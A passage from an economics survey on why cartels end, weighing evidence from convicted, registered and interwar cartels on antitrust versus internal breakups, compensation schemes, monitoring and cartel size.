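For the same reason, these studies cannot show how many cartels go undetected. A group of economists nevertheless cited two of them in a 2014 court brief to support the claim that authorities miss more than two-thirds of conspiracies.

To separate the two chances, researchers need to know why each cartel ended. Levenstein and Suslow collected that information for their 81 cartels and, when estimating the rate of collapse, treated those that authorities broke up as censored. This corrects for cartels that authorities ended early, but the sample still leaves out cartels that collapsed without being discovered.

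The missing collapses can seriously distort the results. Suppose that all cartels collapse at a rate of 10 percent a year and authorities break them up at a rate of 5 percent. Out of 600 cartels, 400 will collapse and authorities will break up 200. If authorities learn of and convict only a quarter of the collapsed cartels, researchers will have 300 convicted cartels to study, of which 100 collapsed. They will correctly find that cartels end at a total rate of 15 percent a year, but will attribute 10 points of it to the authorities and 5 to collapse, the reverse of the true split. Studies of convicted cartels probably overstate the authorities' role in ending cartels, though nobody knows by how much.

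### Finland's registered cartels

One way around these problems is to study legal cartels, which had no need to hide. Austria, Denmark, Germany, Finland, Norway and Sweden all once permitted cartels but required them to register with the government. *Anatomy of Cartel Contracts* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2013) studies the agreements that Finnish cartels drew up. *Cartels Uncovered* (Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen, 2014) estimates how often legal cartels in Finnish manufacturing formed and ended between 1951 and 1990.

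They used a hidden Markov model, which treats each industry as either having a cartel or not and estimates the yearly chance of switching between the two, even if the researcher cannot observe the industry's state every year. Harrington and Wei report that the estimated chance of a cartel forming was 22 percent a year, and the chance of an existing one ending was only 4 percent. At a constant 4 percent, the average cartel would last 25 years. If both rates held for long enough, about 85 percent of the industries would have a cartel at any one time.

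The Finnish figure of 4 percent is less than a quarter of Harrington and Wei's figure for American cartels. Part of the gap must come from the absence of raids, but the Finnish cartels were also different. *An anatomy of cartel contracts*, the later published study of 898 of them, reports that in manufacturing most cartels divided the market exclusively, by region or by product. Many had only two members, and many included terms between firms at different stages of production. A firm that has promised to stay out of its only rival's region is easier to monitor than one that has promised five rivals not to offer discounts. Registers also miss attempts that failed before the firms had anything to register. The Finnish figure is good evidence that legal cartels can last a long time, but weaker evidence about how long price-fixing among many sellers lasts.

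### Cartels that outlived the data

Counting only cartels whose end is on record can also make cartels look shorter-lived than they are. For example, the 3.7-year average for the interwar episodes in Suslow's *Cartel contract duration* (2005) covers only the 28 that ended before the Second World War and leaves out the 43 that were still running when it began.

Dropping the 43 survivors greatly overstates the rate at which cartels end. The 28 completed episodes lasted a combined 104 years, which gives a rate of 27 percent a year. But the survivors' years belong in the calculation too. Levenstein and Suslow report an average of 8.3 years for all 71 episodes, or about 589 years in total. Twenty-eight endings in 589 years is just under 5 percent a year.

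The calculation is correct only if the 8.3 years counts surviving episodes only up to the outbreak of the war. The numbers are consistent with that, since the 43 survivors would then have lasted about 11 years on average, which puts their typical start in 1928, well within the interwar period. If the survivors had lasted only 8 years on average before the war, the rate would be about 6 percent. The small number of endings adds uncertainty, and a range of 3 to 7 percent is reasonable. At a constant 5 percent, the average episode would have lasted about 20 years, but that figure is an extrapolation, because no cartel that began after 1920 could have lasted that long before the war.

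Cartels cut short by the war distort Suslow's estimates less than cartels cut short by investigations distort estimates from convicted cartels. The war interrupted cartels regardless of their strength, whereas an investigation may begin because a cartel is already in trouble. The 5 percent collapse rate may even be too high, because Suslow's strict dating counts some rewritten contracts as endings. Eckbo's and Griffin's older samples of international cartels also include agreements that the war cut short, so their averages of roughly four to seven years may understate how long those cartels would otherwise have lasted.

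The Finnish and interwar estimates suggest that legal cartels ended at a rate of about 4 or 5 percent a year. If illegal cartels collapsed at the same rate, authorities would have to discover about 13 percent of them a year to match the total rate of 17 percent that Harrington and Wei found in the United States. Authorities would then catch about three cartels in four, and few of the specialists whose opinions Connor collected believe the share is that high. If authorities catch only a third, the same formulas give a discovery rate of about 6 percent a year and a collapse rate of 12 percent, more than twice the rate for legal cartels. The higher collapse rate is plausible because illegal cartels must meet in secret, and Harrington and Wei point out that the risk of discovery makes collusion less profitable and so more likely to collapse.

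## How the cause of a breakup is determined

To separate cartels that collapsed from those that were discovered, a researcher has to decide why each one ended, and a breakup often has both an immediate and an underlying cause. For example, a dissatisfied member may report the others to the authorities, who then raid the members' offices and stop the meetings. The raid is the immediate cause of the breakup, and the source of the member's dissatisfaction, such as a quarrel or a fall in profits, is the underlying cause. A researcher who records only the raid will credit the breakup to the authorities and miss the underlying cause.

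### What a confession means

Levenstein and Suslow argue that confessing is a business decision. Suppose the first member to confess escapes all penalties. A firm that leaves the cartel expects the others to go back to competing whether or not it confesses, so it loses nothing more by confessing and is protected from fines. It will therefore leave and confess at the same time, when leaving is more profitable than staying, as in the simple model of cheating.

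Immunity is often incomplete. The European Union often grants only a percentage off the fine, and in the United States customers can still sue a firm that has escaped criminal penalties. If a firm that leaves expects to pay L, staying in is at least as good as leaving when

Π/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ Π − L,

where the other symbols mean the same as in the simple model. With three members, the discount factor they need falls from 0.67 to 0.58 if L is a fifth of Π, so the cartel can survive with less patient members.

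The formula leaves out the penalty that a loyal member faces if another member confesses first. Fear of that penalty may lead a firm to confess while the cartel is still profitable, and such a confession is caused more by the authorities than by trouble inside the cartel. Whether a breakup by confession is classified as an internal collapse or a success for the authorities therefore depends on the firm's motive, which is seldom recorded.

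### Rhône-Poulenc's two cartels

The French chemical company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in methionine, a feed additive, and methylglucamine, an ingredient of the fluids injected into x-ray patients. It confessed to the methionine cartel on 26 May 1999, six days after prosecutors charged Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF over a vitamins cartel to which Rhône-Poulenc also belonged. Its confession did not mention methylglucamine, for which the European Commission later fined it. Levenstein and Suslow attribute the difference to one cartel being profitable and the other not.

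The Commission's records partly support them. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 November 2002* (2004), Rhône-Poulenc and the German company Merck were the world's only producers of methylglucamine pure enough for medical use. According to its *Commission decision of 2 July 2002* (2003), the members of the methionine cartel also made virtually all methionine until about 1989. Then Sumitomo left the cartel, Monsanto entered the market with a liquid version, and prices fell by as much as 30 percent. Degussa, one of the three remaining members, said they later held only 65 percent of the market. Their target price in Europe was 6.20 German marks a kilo in mid-1993 and 5.40 by early 1994. In November of that year, German customers were paying little more than 5.

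But the methionine cartel may still have been worth more to Rhône-Poulenc. The world market for medical-grade methylglucamine was worth about 5.7 million euros in 1999, and the company had less than half of it. Its methionine sales in 1997 were 311 million ecus, the euro's predecessor. If the cartel had raised the methionine price by 1 percent, Rhône-Poulenc would have gained about 3 million a year, more than its total methylglucamine sales. The likely fine for methionine was also far larger. Agence Europe's *Degussa and Nippon Soda fined for forming pet food cartel* (2002) reported that the Commission fined Degussa 118 million euros and would have fined Aventis a similar amount if it had not come forward. Rhône-Poulenc may have confessed to the cartel in which its remaining profit was small compared with the fine it risked.

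It is also possible that the people who decided to confess did not know about the methylglucamine cartel. Different subsidiaries ran the two businesses, and Aventis told the Commission that no other company in the group had taken part in that cartel.

The confession did not end the methionine cartel either. Three months before it, in February 1999, Rhône-Poulenc's senior managers had ordered staff to stop all contact with competitors. An executive had given the same order in the autumn of 1997, but in March 1998 his successor allowed contacts to resume without the quarterly meetings. The Commission presumed that he dropped the meetings because they were easy to notice, when American investigators were already well advanced in the vitamins case. The Commission gives no reason for the final order, which came while Rhône-Poulenc was preparing to merge with the German company Hoechst. Low profits,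 fear of discovery and the merger may all have contributed.

In February 2005 the members of the European wax cartel met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices. Shell applied to the European Commission for leniency on 17 March. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that bargaining problems undermined the cartel, but their only evidence for Shell's motive is the order of events. The motive is clearer in the laminated tubes cartel, where a member applied for amnesty because it wanted to sell in the United States and the cartel agreement kept it out.

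### How Levenstein and Suslow sorted 81 cartels

Of the 81 convicted cartels, 21 faced prosecution in both the United States and the European Union, 19 only in the United States, and 41 only in the European Union. Levenstein and Suslow worked from press releases by the American, European, and Canadian authorities, Commission decisions, European court judgments, and the trade and business press.

The researchers were able to assign a single cause of breakup to 79 of the 81 cartels, choosing the one they judged most important at the end. In the vitamin B2 cartel, for example, members cheated and Chinese producers were taking sales, but the researchers decided that Chinese exports had ended the cartel. Vitamin B6 was a simpler case, because China's share of the world market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993.

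Levenstein and Suslow then sorted the causes into two groups. An antitrust breakup is one that the authorities bring about without a member coming forward voluntarily, for example after a customer's complaint, a whistleblower's tip or an earlier investigation of another cartel. A natural breakup results from cheating, the growth of outside producers or a member's decision to confess. If an investigation of one cartel leads to another, they treat the second breakup as antitrust even if a member supplied the evidence, because a firm already in trouble over one cartel may confess to another under duress. They give Rhône-Poulenc as an example, and also use its choice between two cartels to show that confessions depend on profit.

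The last column of the table is the number of breakups divided by the cartels' combined 654 years of operation. The average durations for the two groups are also calculated from the study's figures.

| Cause of breakup | Cartels | Mean duration (years) | Breakups per 100 years of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-on investigation | 13 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Other detection, including whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 | 4.4 |
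| All antitrust breakups | 49 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Confession (amnesty application) | 17 | 10.3 | 2.6 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Growing fringe | 7 | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| All other breakups | 32 | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| All cartels | 81 | 8.1 | 12.4 |

The mean durations show how long cartels lasted before each kind of breakup, but not how often each kind occurred. Cartels that ended through cheating lasted 7.7 years on average, yet cheating ended only one cartel for every 109 years of collusion. Most of the others ended for a different reason first. Cartels that ended in a confession lasted longest, partly because the United States did not offer automatic immunity until 1993 and the European Commission had no leniency policy until 1996, so a cartel that began in the early 1980s could hardly have ended in a confession in its first ten years.

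### Two risks at once

Statisticians call this a competing risks problem, because whichever kind of breakup comes first prevents the other. Levenstein and Suslow estimate a separate rate for each:

h_A(t) = a(t) × exp(β_A · x)

h_N(t) = b(t) × exp(β_N · x)

h_A is the rate of antitrust breakups among cartels of age t, and h_N is the rate of natural ones. a(t) and b(t) are the baseline rates at that age, and x lists the cartel's features, such as the number of members. Each feature has one coefficient in β_A and another in β_N, so a feature can make antitrust breakups more likely and natural ones less likely. The estimate for each kind of breakup treats the other kind as censored, so both estimates use all 654 cartel-years.

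The method assumes that, among cartels with the same measured features, the two risks are independent. This assumption is less plausible for confessions, because a firm that expects a raid has more reason to confess.

On simple averages, antitrust breakups ended about 7.5 percent of active cartels a year, and all other breakups ended about 5 percent. The 5 percent includes the 17 confessions and the two breakups of unknown cause, which the researchers counted as natural when they estimated the model. Cheating and outside producers alone ended about 2 percent a year. With no other causes and a constant rate, about 77 percent of cartels would have lasted five years at 5 percent, and about 90 percent at 2 percent.

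Moving cases between groups can change which kind of breakup is more common. If the 13 follow-on cases counted as natural because a member often supplied the evidence, there would be 45 natural breakups and 36 antitrust ones, or about 7 and 5.5 percent a year. If the 17 confessions counted as antitrust instead, 66 of the 81 breakups would be antitrust ones, or about 10 percent a year. Levenstein and Suslow's grouping falls between these two.

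The 2 percent figure is based on only 13 breakups, so allowing for sampling error alone, the true rate could be from about 1 to 3.5 percent. The breakups are also not fully independent. At least three of the seven cartels that lost out to outside producers sold vitamins (B1, B2 and B6), and Chinese exporters undermined all three.

The collapsed cartels missing from the data affect these rates too. Some come to light later, like the vitamin B6 cartel, whose members abandoned it in 1994, seven years before the Commission's decision on vitamins. Many others do not, so the 2 percent rate of collapse is probably too low for illegal cartels in general, and the 5 percent rate may be too low as well. The 7.5 percent rate for antitrust breakups is probably too high, because it leaves out the years of collusion in cartels that nobody caught.

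### Causes in the case studies

In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow counted the causes of cartel breakup in 19 case-study industries. Outside producers and disputes over terms ended the most cartels in these industries, and legal action ended only a few.

| Cause | 50 episodes in 19 industries | 81 convicted cartels |
|---|---|---|
| Outside producers | Just over a third | 9% |
| Disputes over terms | About a quarter | Not a category |
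| War | 15% | None |
| Authorities or courts, without a confession | A little over 10% | 60% |
| Confession | Not a category | 21% |
| Cheating | 6% | 7% |

The shares in the first column do not add up to 100 percent because some studies gave no cause and some cartels were still running when historians wrote about them. The second column leaves out two cases whose cause is unknown.

The biggest difference, the role of the authorities, mostly reflects when and where the cartels operated. Many of the 19 industries had their cartels before 1940, often in countries where cartels were legal. German potash producers and Swedish brewers had little to fear from prosecutors, and no authority offered them immunity for confessing. The 81 modern cartels are in the data because the authorities convicted them, and no world war interrupted them.

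Disputes over terms are missing from the second column because the later study had no category for them. The wax cartel broke up weeks after a failed price meeting, but the immediate cause of the breakup was a confession. The aluminium phosphide cartel shows how much the label can depend on the researcher. The 2006 survey describes a major producer refusing to raise prices, which sounds like a dispute over terms. In the later study, Levenstein and Suslow attributed the same breakup to cheating because one producer charged far less than the target price.

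The cause of a breakup is also ambiguous in some of the case studies. When a new producer entered and the cartel's members invited it to join but could not agree on its share, Levenstein and Suslow recorded a bargaining problem. Outside producers therefore contributed to more of these breakups than the third attributed to them in the table.

Levenstein and Suslow also counted every breakdown in the case studies of industries that formed cartels repeatedly, including eight episodes in potash alone, but only the final breakup of each convicted cartel. In the European pre-insulated pipe cartel, one producer, Løgstør, rejected the terms that ABB, the market leader, had proposed. ABB reacted angrily, prices fell by 20 percent in major markets, and the firms stopped meeting as a group for a time. Levenstein and Suslow treat the cartel as having survived because the producers stayed in contact.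 A stricter rule might have counted two cartels, the first of which ended in a dispute.

Historians can also use sources that prosecutors do not need. A competition authority has to prove that firms colluded and for how long, but not why one of them lost interest. In the methionine case, the Commission established who gave the order to stop and roughly when, but did not determine why. A historian with the company's internal papers might have found the reason.

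Both tallies attribute only 6 or 7 percent of breakups to cheating. Older studies give much higher figures, but they count secret price-cutting and open disagreement over market shares together as internal conflict. Such conflict ended 44 and 59 percent of the cartels in Eckbo's two samples and contributed to the end of a third of Griffin's. The case studies are detailed enough to separate disputes from cheating, and in them disputes were about four times as common.

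Suslow's data on interwar cartels provide a rough check on whether to count confessions as natural breakups. By the 2006 survey's percentages, 17 of her 71 episodes ended through internal conflict or cheating and 11 through outside producers or substitutes. War and antitrust indictments ended the rest. Over roughly 589 years of collusion, internal conflict ended about 3 percent of cartels a year and outside competition about 2 percent, or just under 5 percent in total. The modern cartels ended at almost the same rate if confessions count as natural breakups, but at less than half that rate if they do not. One explanation is that members who would once have quarrelled and left now report the others when they leave. The similar rates may also be a coincidence, since many of the modern cartels that collapsed are missing from the data and the interwar cartels were mostly legal.

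## Cheating, disputes over terms and the number of members

Levenstein and Suslow attributed only six of the 81 modern breakups and three of the fifty endings in the case studies to secret price-cutting, which Stigler had expected to be the main threat to a cartel. Cheating itself was much more common. Members of many of the 81 cartels cheated occasionally, and in some cartels they cheated throughout. Levenstein and Suslow report that the other members tolerated small violations or punished them lightly. In most theoretical models, by contrast, a detected violation sets off a price war or ends the cartel.

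The count of six depends on the researchers' judgement. An earlier version of the study, *Determinants of International Cartel Duration and the Role of Cartel Organization* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), attributed only two of 72 breakups mainly to cheating, and those two cartels lasted a year and a half on average. The six in the final version averaged 7.7 years. If they include the original two with the same dates, the other four lasted about eleven years on average, so cheating can destroy older cartels too. The earlier version also mentions cartels with a history of cheating that ended when a member applied for amnesty, which it counts as confessions. If cheating lay behind all 17 confessions, it would account for 23 of the 81 breakups, or 28 percent. The true share is lower, because some members confessed for other reasons, such as the firm in the laminated tubes cartel that wanted to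 sell in the United States. But cheating may also have destroyed many cartels that no authority ever noticed.

Cheating therefore seldom ended the cartels on record. But members went to great trouble to prevent it, which suggests that Stigler was right about the temptation to cheat.

### Price wars over terms

A cartel's price may fall suddenly for several reasons. A member may be secretly selling below the agreed price, or the others may have cut their prices to punish a member they suspect of doing so. A member in an open dispute over the terms may also cut its price to force the others to offer it a better deal. Levenstein calls this a bargaining price war.

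In Green and Porter's model, the threat of a price war deters cheating, and price wars break out when demand falls unexpectedly. These wars last a limited time and leave the terms of the agreement unchanged, so occasional ones are a normal part of a working cartel. A bargaining price war, by contrast, starts with a dispute over the terms and ends when the members agree on new ones or abandon the agreement.

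Economists have tested the idea most often on the Joint Executive Committee, the American railroad cartel of the 1880s. Its records show fairly conclusively that the railroads switched back and forth between cooperating and competing, but that pattern fits both Stigler's theory and Green and Porter's. The economist Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that the railroad cartels failed because their members could not stop one another from cheating. Thomas Ulen disputed this in 1979, and most later researchers followed him in treating the committee as a cartel that worked. Levenstein and Suslow think MacAvoy's point has been lost. They report that the northern railroads' pools generally lasted two to five years, and that new competitors or secret cheating eventually broke up each one. Some writers attribute the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, to the railroads'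 repeated failure to control rates on their own.

The railroads' customers also learned to expect price wars. Grain brokers stored grain in Chicago until the next one, which made each price war more expensive for the railroads because they had to carry the stored grain at low rates. The storage may also have helped to start price wars, since a railroad that lost traffic because of it could easily suspect a rival of offering discounts.

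The bromine producers fought price wars over the terms of their agreements, but usually not over ordinary violations. Under the international agreement between the American and German producers, a firm that broke the agreement typically negotiated a payment to the firms it had harmed. The threat of retaliation still mattered, as the theory predicts. The American firm Dow Chemical kept to the agreement until the First World War stopped the German producers from exporting. Dow then saw that they could no longer punish it, and began selling in the regions that the agreement reserved for them.

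The price war in pre-insulated pipes, the plastic-coated pipes that carry hot water for district heating, began when Løgstør rejected ABB's proposal, so it was clearly about terms. Lack of information probably did not cause it, because the cartel had the firms' auditors certify each member's annual sales. Bishnupriya Gupta found that price wars in the tea industry in 1931 and 1932 were also part of bargaining over terms.

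Other cartels responded to violations much less forcefully than the theory requires. Members of the Sugar Institute, an association of American sugar refiners, either ignored violations or matched them, except in the South. The economist Jonathan Baker found that unexpected falls in demand in the American steel industry of the 1930s led to short, shallow episodes of competition.

Among the 81 modern cartels, nearly all members faced a threat of punishment, but Levenstein and Suslow found actual punishment in only 19 percent, or about 15 cartels. Punishment sometimes took forms other than a price war. Mitsubishi, for instance, tried to cut off supplies of thermal fax paper to firms that refused to sell it at the recommended price. In the cases with enough detail, members seemed to fight over what the terms should be as well as whether someone had broken them. Levenstein and Suslow conclude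 that an actual price war, unlike the threat of one, is rarely a sign of a successful cartel.

### How members monitor one another

Most cartels try to detect cheating by their members. Of the 81 cartels, 79 percent exchanged sales information to monitor members, and all of them met in person. The producers of industrial copper tubes set target prices every autumn and met again in the spring to check market shares. They also appointed a market leader in each territory, who tracked visits to customers and told the others how contracts were going. Customers who sued the makers of DRAM, a type of computer memory, alleged that the firms had set up a shared email list because calling and writing to one another separately had become inconvenient.

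Some cartels paid outsiders to collect and combine members' figures. Most members of the European cartonboard cartel sent reports on orders, production, sales and unused capacity to Fides, a Zurich company that ran information exchanges for several industries. Fides sent back totals, which were supposed to be anonymous. A firm cannot tell from totals who is cheating, but if it has lost sales, they help it judge whether the whole market has shrunk. Firms in Green and Porter's model lack this information.

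Dividing up the market makes monitoring easier, and 80 percent of the cartels assigned regions, customers or market shares to particular members. In vitamin B2, Hoffmann-La Roche could monitor its partner Takeda by reading the Japanese government's export statistics, because Takeda was the only member that produced in Japan. A joint sales agency goes further by selling on the members' behalf. Seven of the 19 case-study industries used one, but none of the 81 modern cartels did, probably because the authorities would easily notice it.

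The evidence on whether a single sales agent helps cartels last is mixed. Levenstein and Suslow report that Dick found cartels with a single agent less likely to fail, but in the same study those cartels had a shorter median life.

A cartel also needs a way to deal with the suspected cheating that monitoring turns up. The Sugar Institute's members met every week and, according to the economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, used the institute as a kind of court, where an accused firm could try to prove its innocence. The members also settled questions that the original agreement had left open and added rules when firms found new ways to cheat. For example, a refiner that keeps to the agreed price can still attract customers with easier credit or cheaper delivery.

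In the citric acid cartel, which fixed prices from 1991 to 1995, senior executives known as "the masters" set the broad terms, while managers known as "the sherpas" ran the cartel from day to day. The firms shared sales figures every month and compared totals at the end of the year. This division of labour lets managers adjust the details without reopening the bargain between the firms.

### How a compensation scheme works

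A third of the 81 cartels had a compensation scheme, a rule agreed in advance for how members that sold more than their share would compensate those that sold less. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that got ahead of its quota had to slow its sales so that the others could catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the firms that had fallen short. The citric acid producers had a similar rule, under which a firm that exceeded its quota bought from one that had fallen short the year before. Direct payments would have the same effect, but they leave a paper trail, whereas competitors often have ordinary reasons to buy from one another.

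A made-up example shows why such a rule is useful. Firms A and B each have a quota of 100 tonnes. The cartel price is 10 euros a kilo and production costs 6 euros a kilo, so each expects a profit of 400,000 euros. In one year A sells 120 tonnes and B only 80. Customers may have switched to A by chance, or A may have attracted them with a secret price of 9.50 euros. Under the rule, A must buy the extra 20 tonnes from B at the cartel price instead of producing them.

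| Profit in thousands of euros | Customers switched by chance | A cheated on price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A, without the rule | 480 | 420 |
| Firm B, without the rule | 320 | 320 |
| Firm A, with the rule | 400 | 340 |
| Firm B, with the rule | 400 | 400 |

With the rule, B earns its expected profit whether A cheated or was just lucky, so B has no reason to start a price war and does not need to find out which happened. A earns its expected profit if it was lucky and loses 60,000 euros if it cheated. Without the rule, A would gain 20,000 euros by cheating, and B would have to guess whether it had.

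The rule works only if the firms know how much each of them sold. A firm that hides the extra 20 tonnes keeps the whole gain, so cartels that use such schemes also exchange sales data. The economists Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz showed in 2011 that, when demand fluctuates and firms cannot see one another's prices and sales, a well-designed combination of sales reports and payments between firms can make honest reporting worthwhile.

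### Compensation, punishment and the risk of breakup

Levenstein and Suslow estimated how these arrangements relate to natural breakups, which include those caused by confessions, cheating or the growth of producers outside the cartel. The table gives their hazard ratios, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals are calculated from their published test statistics and account only for sampling error.

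| Feature | Share of the 81 cartels | Hazard ratio, natural breakup | Hazard ratio, antitrust breakup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 33% | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.6) | Not in the model |
| Active trade association | 31% | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.8) | 2.52 |
| Actual punishment | 19% | 4.11 (1.2 to 14) | 0.39 |
| Division of the market | 80% | 0.59 (0.2 to 1.7) | 0.23 |

Natural breakups ended about 5 percent of the cartels a year overall. If cartels with compensation schemes account for a third of the years of collusion, a ratio of 0.14 implies that natural breakups ended about 7 percent a year of those without a scheme and 1 percent of those with one. If natural breakup were the only risk, about 70 of 100 cartels without a scheme would last five years, compared with 95 of 100 with one.

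The ranges are wide because all the estimates for natural breakups rest on only 32 cases. Only six of these were mainly due to cheating, so the data cannot show whether compensation schemes prevented cheating in particular. The ratios for compensation schemes and trade associations stay much the same when Levenstein and Suslow change the other variables in the model. But the punishment ratio falls to 2.47, no longer clearly different from 1, when they add a measure of industry concentration. That measure was available for only 57 cartels, so the change may come from losing the other 24. Exchanging sales data had no clear effect on natural breakups, perhaps because nearly every cartel did it.

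An active trade association gives members a place to communicate and settle disputes, but it also creates documents and attracts attention. If natural breakups end 5 percent of cartels without an association each year and antitrust breakups end 7.5 percent (the average rates for the whole sample), the ratios imply rates of about 1 percent and 19 percent for cartels with one. Cartels with an association would then be more stable internally but would end sooner. None of the 81 cartels relied on an American association, from which Levenstein and Suslow infer that American associations have learned to stay away from price-fixing.

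Cartels that punished their members show the opposite pattern, with more natural breakups and fewer antitrust ones. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that price wars make a market look competitive and reduce complaints from customers. The high ratio for natural breakups is evidence against the idea that price wars are a routine part of a healthy cartel, but it does not show that threats of punishment are useless. Nobody has to carry out a threat that works perfectly, so the cartels that did punish are mostly those where the threat had already failed.

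### Whether the arrangements make cartels last

Cartels that adopt compensation schemes may differ in other ways from those that do not. Members who trust one another can agree on a scheme more easily, and might have stayed together without it. Levenstein and Suslow acknowledge that the ratio probably reflects trust as well as the scheme's effect on incentives. The type of product may also explain both how members organise a cartel and how long it lasts. The American electrical equipment cartel of the 1950s used a formula nicknamed "phases of the moon" to rotate orders for switchgear, which customers bought often and in small amounts. A single order for a turbine generator could make up a year's sales, so no formula would work and the firms had to stay in constant contact.

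A further problem is that Levenstein and Suslow recorded each feature once for a cartel's whole life, so a cartel that set up a compensation scheme in its eighth year counts as having had one from the start. This can make schemes seem to prolong cartels, because cartels that last longer have more time to set one up. Suppose that 12 percent of all cartels end each year, and that half of those that reach their fifth anniversary then adopt a scheme that has no effect. Because the adopters had to survive five years first, only 7.5 percent of them would end per year of collusion, compared with about 15 percent of the others, and the scheme would appear to halve the rate of breakup.

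This distortion could account for part of the 0.14 ratio but is unlikely to explain all of it. It matters less for trade associations, most of which already existed when the cartel began. Long-lived cartels also have more time to punish a member, which should make punishment look harmless, yet its ratio is 4.11. The more serious doubt about that figure is that members may punish one another because the cartel is already in trouble.

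Some cartels use a scheme in which members exchange private information and make transfers to one another. Economists named it after a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive. Fragile cartels may be the ones that most need the scheme, so simply comparing cartels with and without it could make it look less useful than it is. Zhou (2012), in *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication*, tried to separate the scheme's effect on duration from this selection in 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980.

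The method, instrumental variables, relies on a factor that affects how long a cartel lasts only by affecting whether it adopts the scheme. Zhou used the number of national languages among the members. Top executives negotiate the main agreement and can usually manage in a common language, but many of the lower-level managers who exchange the regular sales figures speak only their own. Cartels with more languages used the scheme less often. If language affects duration only through the scheme, the difference in duration between cartels with few and many languages can be used to estimate the scheme's effect.

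Before this correction, Zhou found only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship between the scheme and duration. After the correction, the scheme appeared to reduce the likelihood of breakup more than sevenfold. This implies that the cartels that adopted the scheme were otherwise much more fragile than the rest.

Levenstein and Suslow's ratio of 0.14 is also a sevenfold reduction, but they found it without any correction, where Zhou found almost nothing, so the two results agree less than they seem to. If Zhou is right about which cartels adopt schemes, correcting Levenstein and Suslow's estimate should make the reduction even larger. If Levenstein and Suslow are right about trust, the correction should make it smaller.

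Zhou's result also depends heavily on the assumption that language affects how long a cartel lasts only by affecting whether it has a scheme. Firms that speak different languages may find it harder to build trust or settle disputes, and they may be further apart and have less in common. Any of these could shorten a cartel's life whether or not it had a scheme, and the difference would be wrongly attributed to the scheme. Zhou tried to rule out such explanations, but the paper is a preliminary draft. It also cites a 2010 study of European Commission cases by De, which found no evidence that transfers between members affected duration.

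Other evidence suggests that organisation matters. Suslow found that interwar cartels with self-imposed penalties lasted longer. Jason Taylor studied the industry agreements that the American government allowed from 1933 to 1935, and found that those with explicit monitoring and quotas reduced output more. But Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Robert Pindyck argued that organisation made little difference to the mercury cartel between Spain and Italy, because firms will find ways to cooperate if there is enough profit in it. Compensation schemes plausibly help cartels survive, but the data do not show by how much.

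### Large buyers

Dick's study of American export cartels gives some support to Stigler's prediction that cartels are weaker against a few large buyers. Those that sold mostly to a few importing countries tended to break up sooner, although a country is a poor stand-in for a single large customer. Among the modern cartels, those with highly concentrated customers had a lower estimated rate of natural breakup (hazard ratio 0.42), the opposite of what Stigler predicted. But the estimate is not statistically significant, and only about 6 percent of the sample had such customers.

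Many large buyers seem to have put up with cartels. The citric acid producers sold to Mars, Coca-Cola and Procter & Gamble, and the vitamin producers sold to Kellogg and Tyson Foods. Levenstein and Suslow know of only one international cartel in their survey that was investigated because a large customer complained. In that case, a steel firm complained to the US Department of Justice about the graphite electrode producers.

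One explanation is that large buyers often got better terms than their competitors. Sorbate producers set a separate target price for customers they called "ultrabig". In the Dutch market for bitumen, which binds road surfaces, the largest road builders colluded with the suppliers to limit the rebates that smaller builders received. A big firm that pays a little more for its materials may still benefit if its smaller rivals pay much more.

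Other buyers tried to break up cartels. Rayon customers spread rumours that some producers were cheating, to tempt others to cheat too. Buyers of bromine and potash tried to produce their own. Large buyers can therefore weaken a cartel, as Stigler thought, but its members can often buy their cooperation.

### Evidence on the number of members

The evidence does not clearly show that cartels with more members break up sooner, although there are reasons to expect it. In the simple model of cheating, a cartel is harder to sustain with more members, and extra members also make it harder to work out who has cheated.

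The 81 modern cartels had between two and 35 members, with an average of 7.4. Levenstein and Suslow estimated a hazard ratio for natural breakup of 0.94 for each additional member. Taken at face value, this means that larger cartels were slightly more durable, but the ratio is not significantly different from 1. Its uncertainty range is about 0.83 to 1.06, so ten additional members could mean a breakup rate anywhere from a sixth as high to almost twice as high. Levenstein and Suslow also tested whether cartels became less stable above some critical size, because the economist Reinhard Selten had argued in 1973 that cooperation gets much harder with more than about five firms. They found no significant effect.

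Posner found that American cartels with more members lasted longer. Of 79 cartels with ten or fewer members, 52 percent lasted six years or more, compared with 64 percent of 28 larger cartels. If size made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Posner also measured duration up to when the government filed its complaint, so a large cartel that took a long time to investigate may look more durable than it was.

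Dick found that American export cartels with more members tended to last longer, and the result was statistically significant. Levenstein and Suslow included this result in their survey but overlooked it in their later study, where they write that no cross-industry study has found an effect of the number of members. Another study in the survey found that cartels with more members tended to end sooner, but that result was not significant.

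The relationship between duration and concentration, the share of the market held by the largest firms, is equally unclear. In George Hay and Daniel Kelley's 1974 study, most American conspiracies that lasted ten years or more were in highly concentrated markets. But Jacquemin and colleagues found no significant effect among the Japanese export cartels, and the hazard ratio for the modern international cartels was 1.00. Most of the modern cartels were in highly concentrated industries, where the four largest firms held about 75 percent of the market on average, so there may be too few from less concentrated industries to detect a difference.

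The case studies show how many exceptions there are to the theory.

| Industry | Members | Mean duration of episodes (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads, American Midwest | 3–4 | 1.7 |
| Cement, South Africa | 4 | 40 |
| Parcel delivery, United States | 5 | 28.5 |
| Ocean shipping | 2–8 | 51 |
| Railroads, American South | 15 | 5 |
| Coal | 70–100 | 20 |
| Beer, Sweden | 23–193 | 29 |
| Tea | 349 | 3.5 |
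| Beer, United States | 550–780 | 9 |

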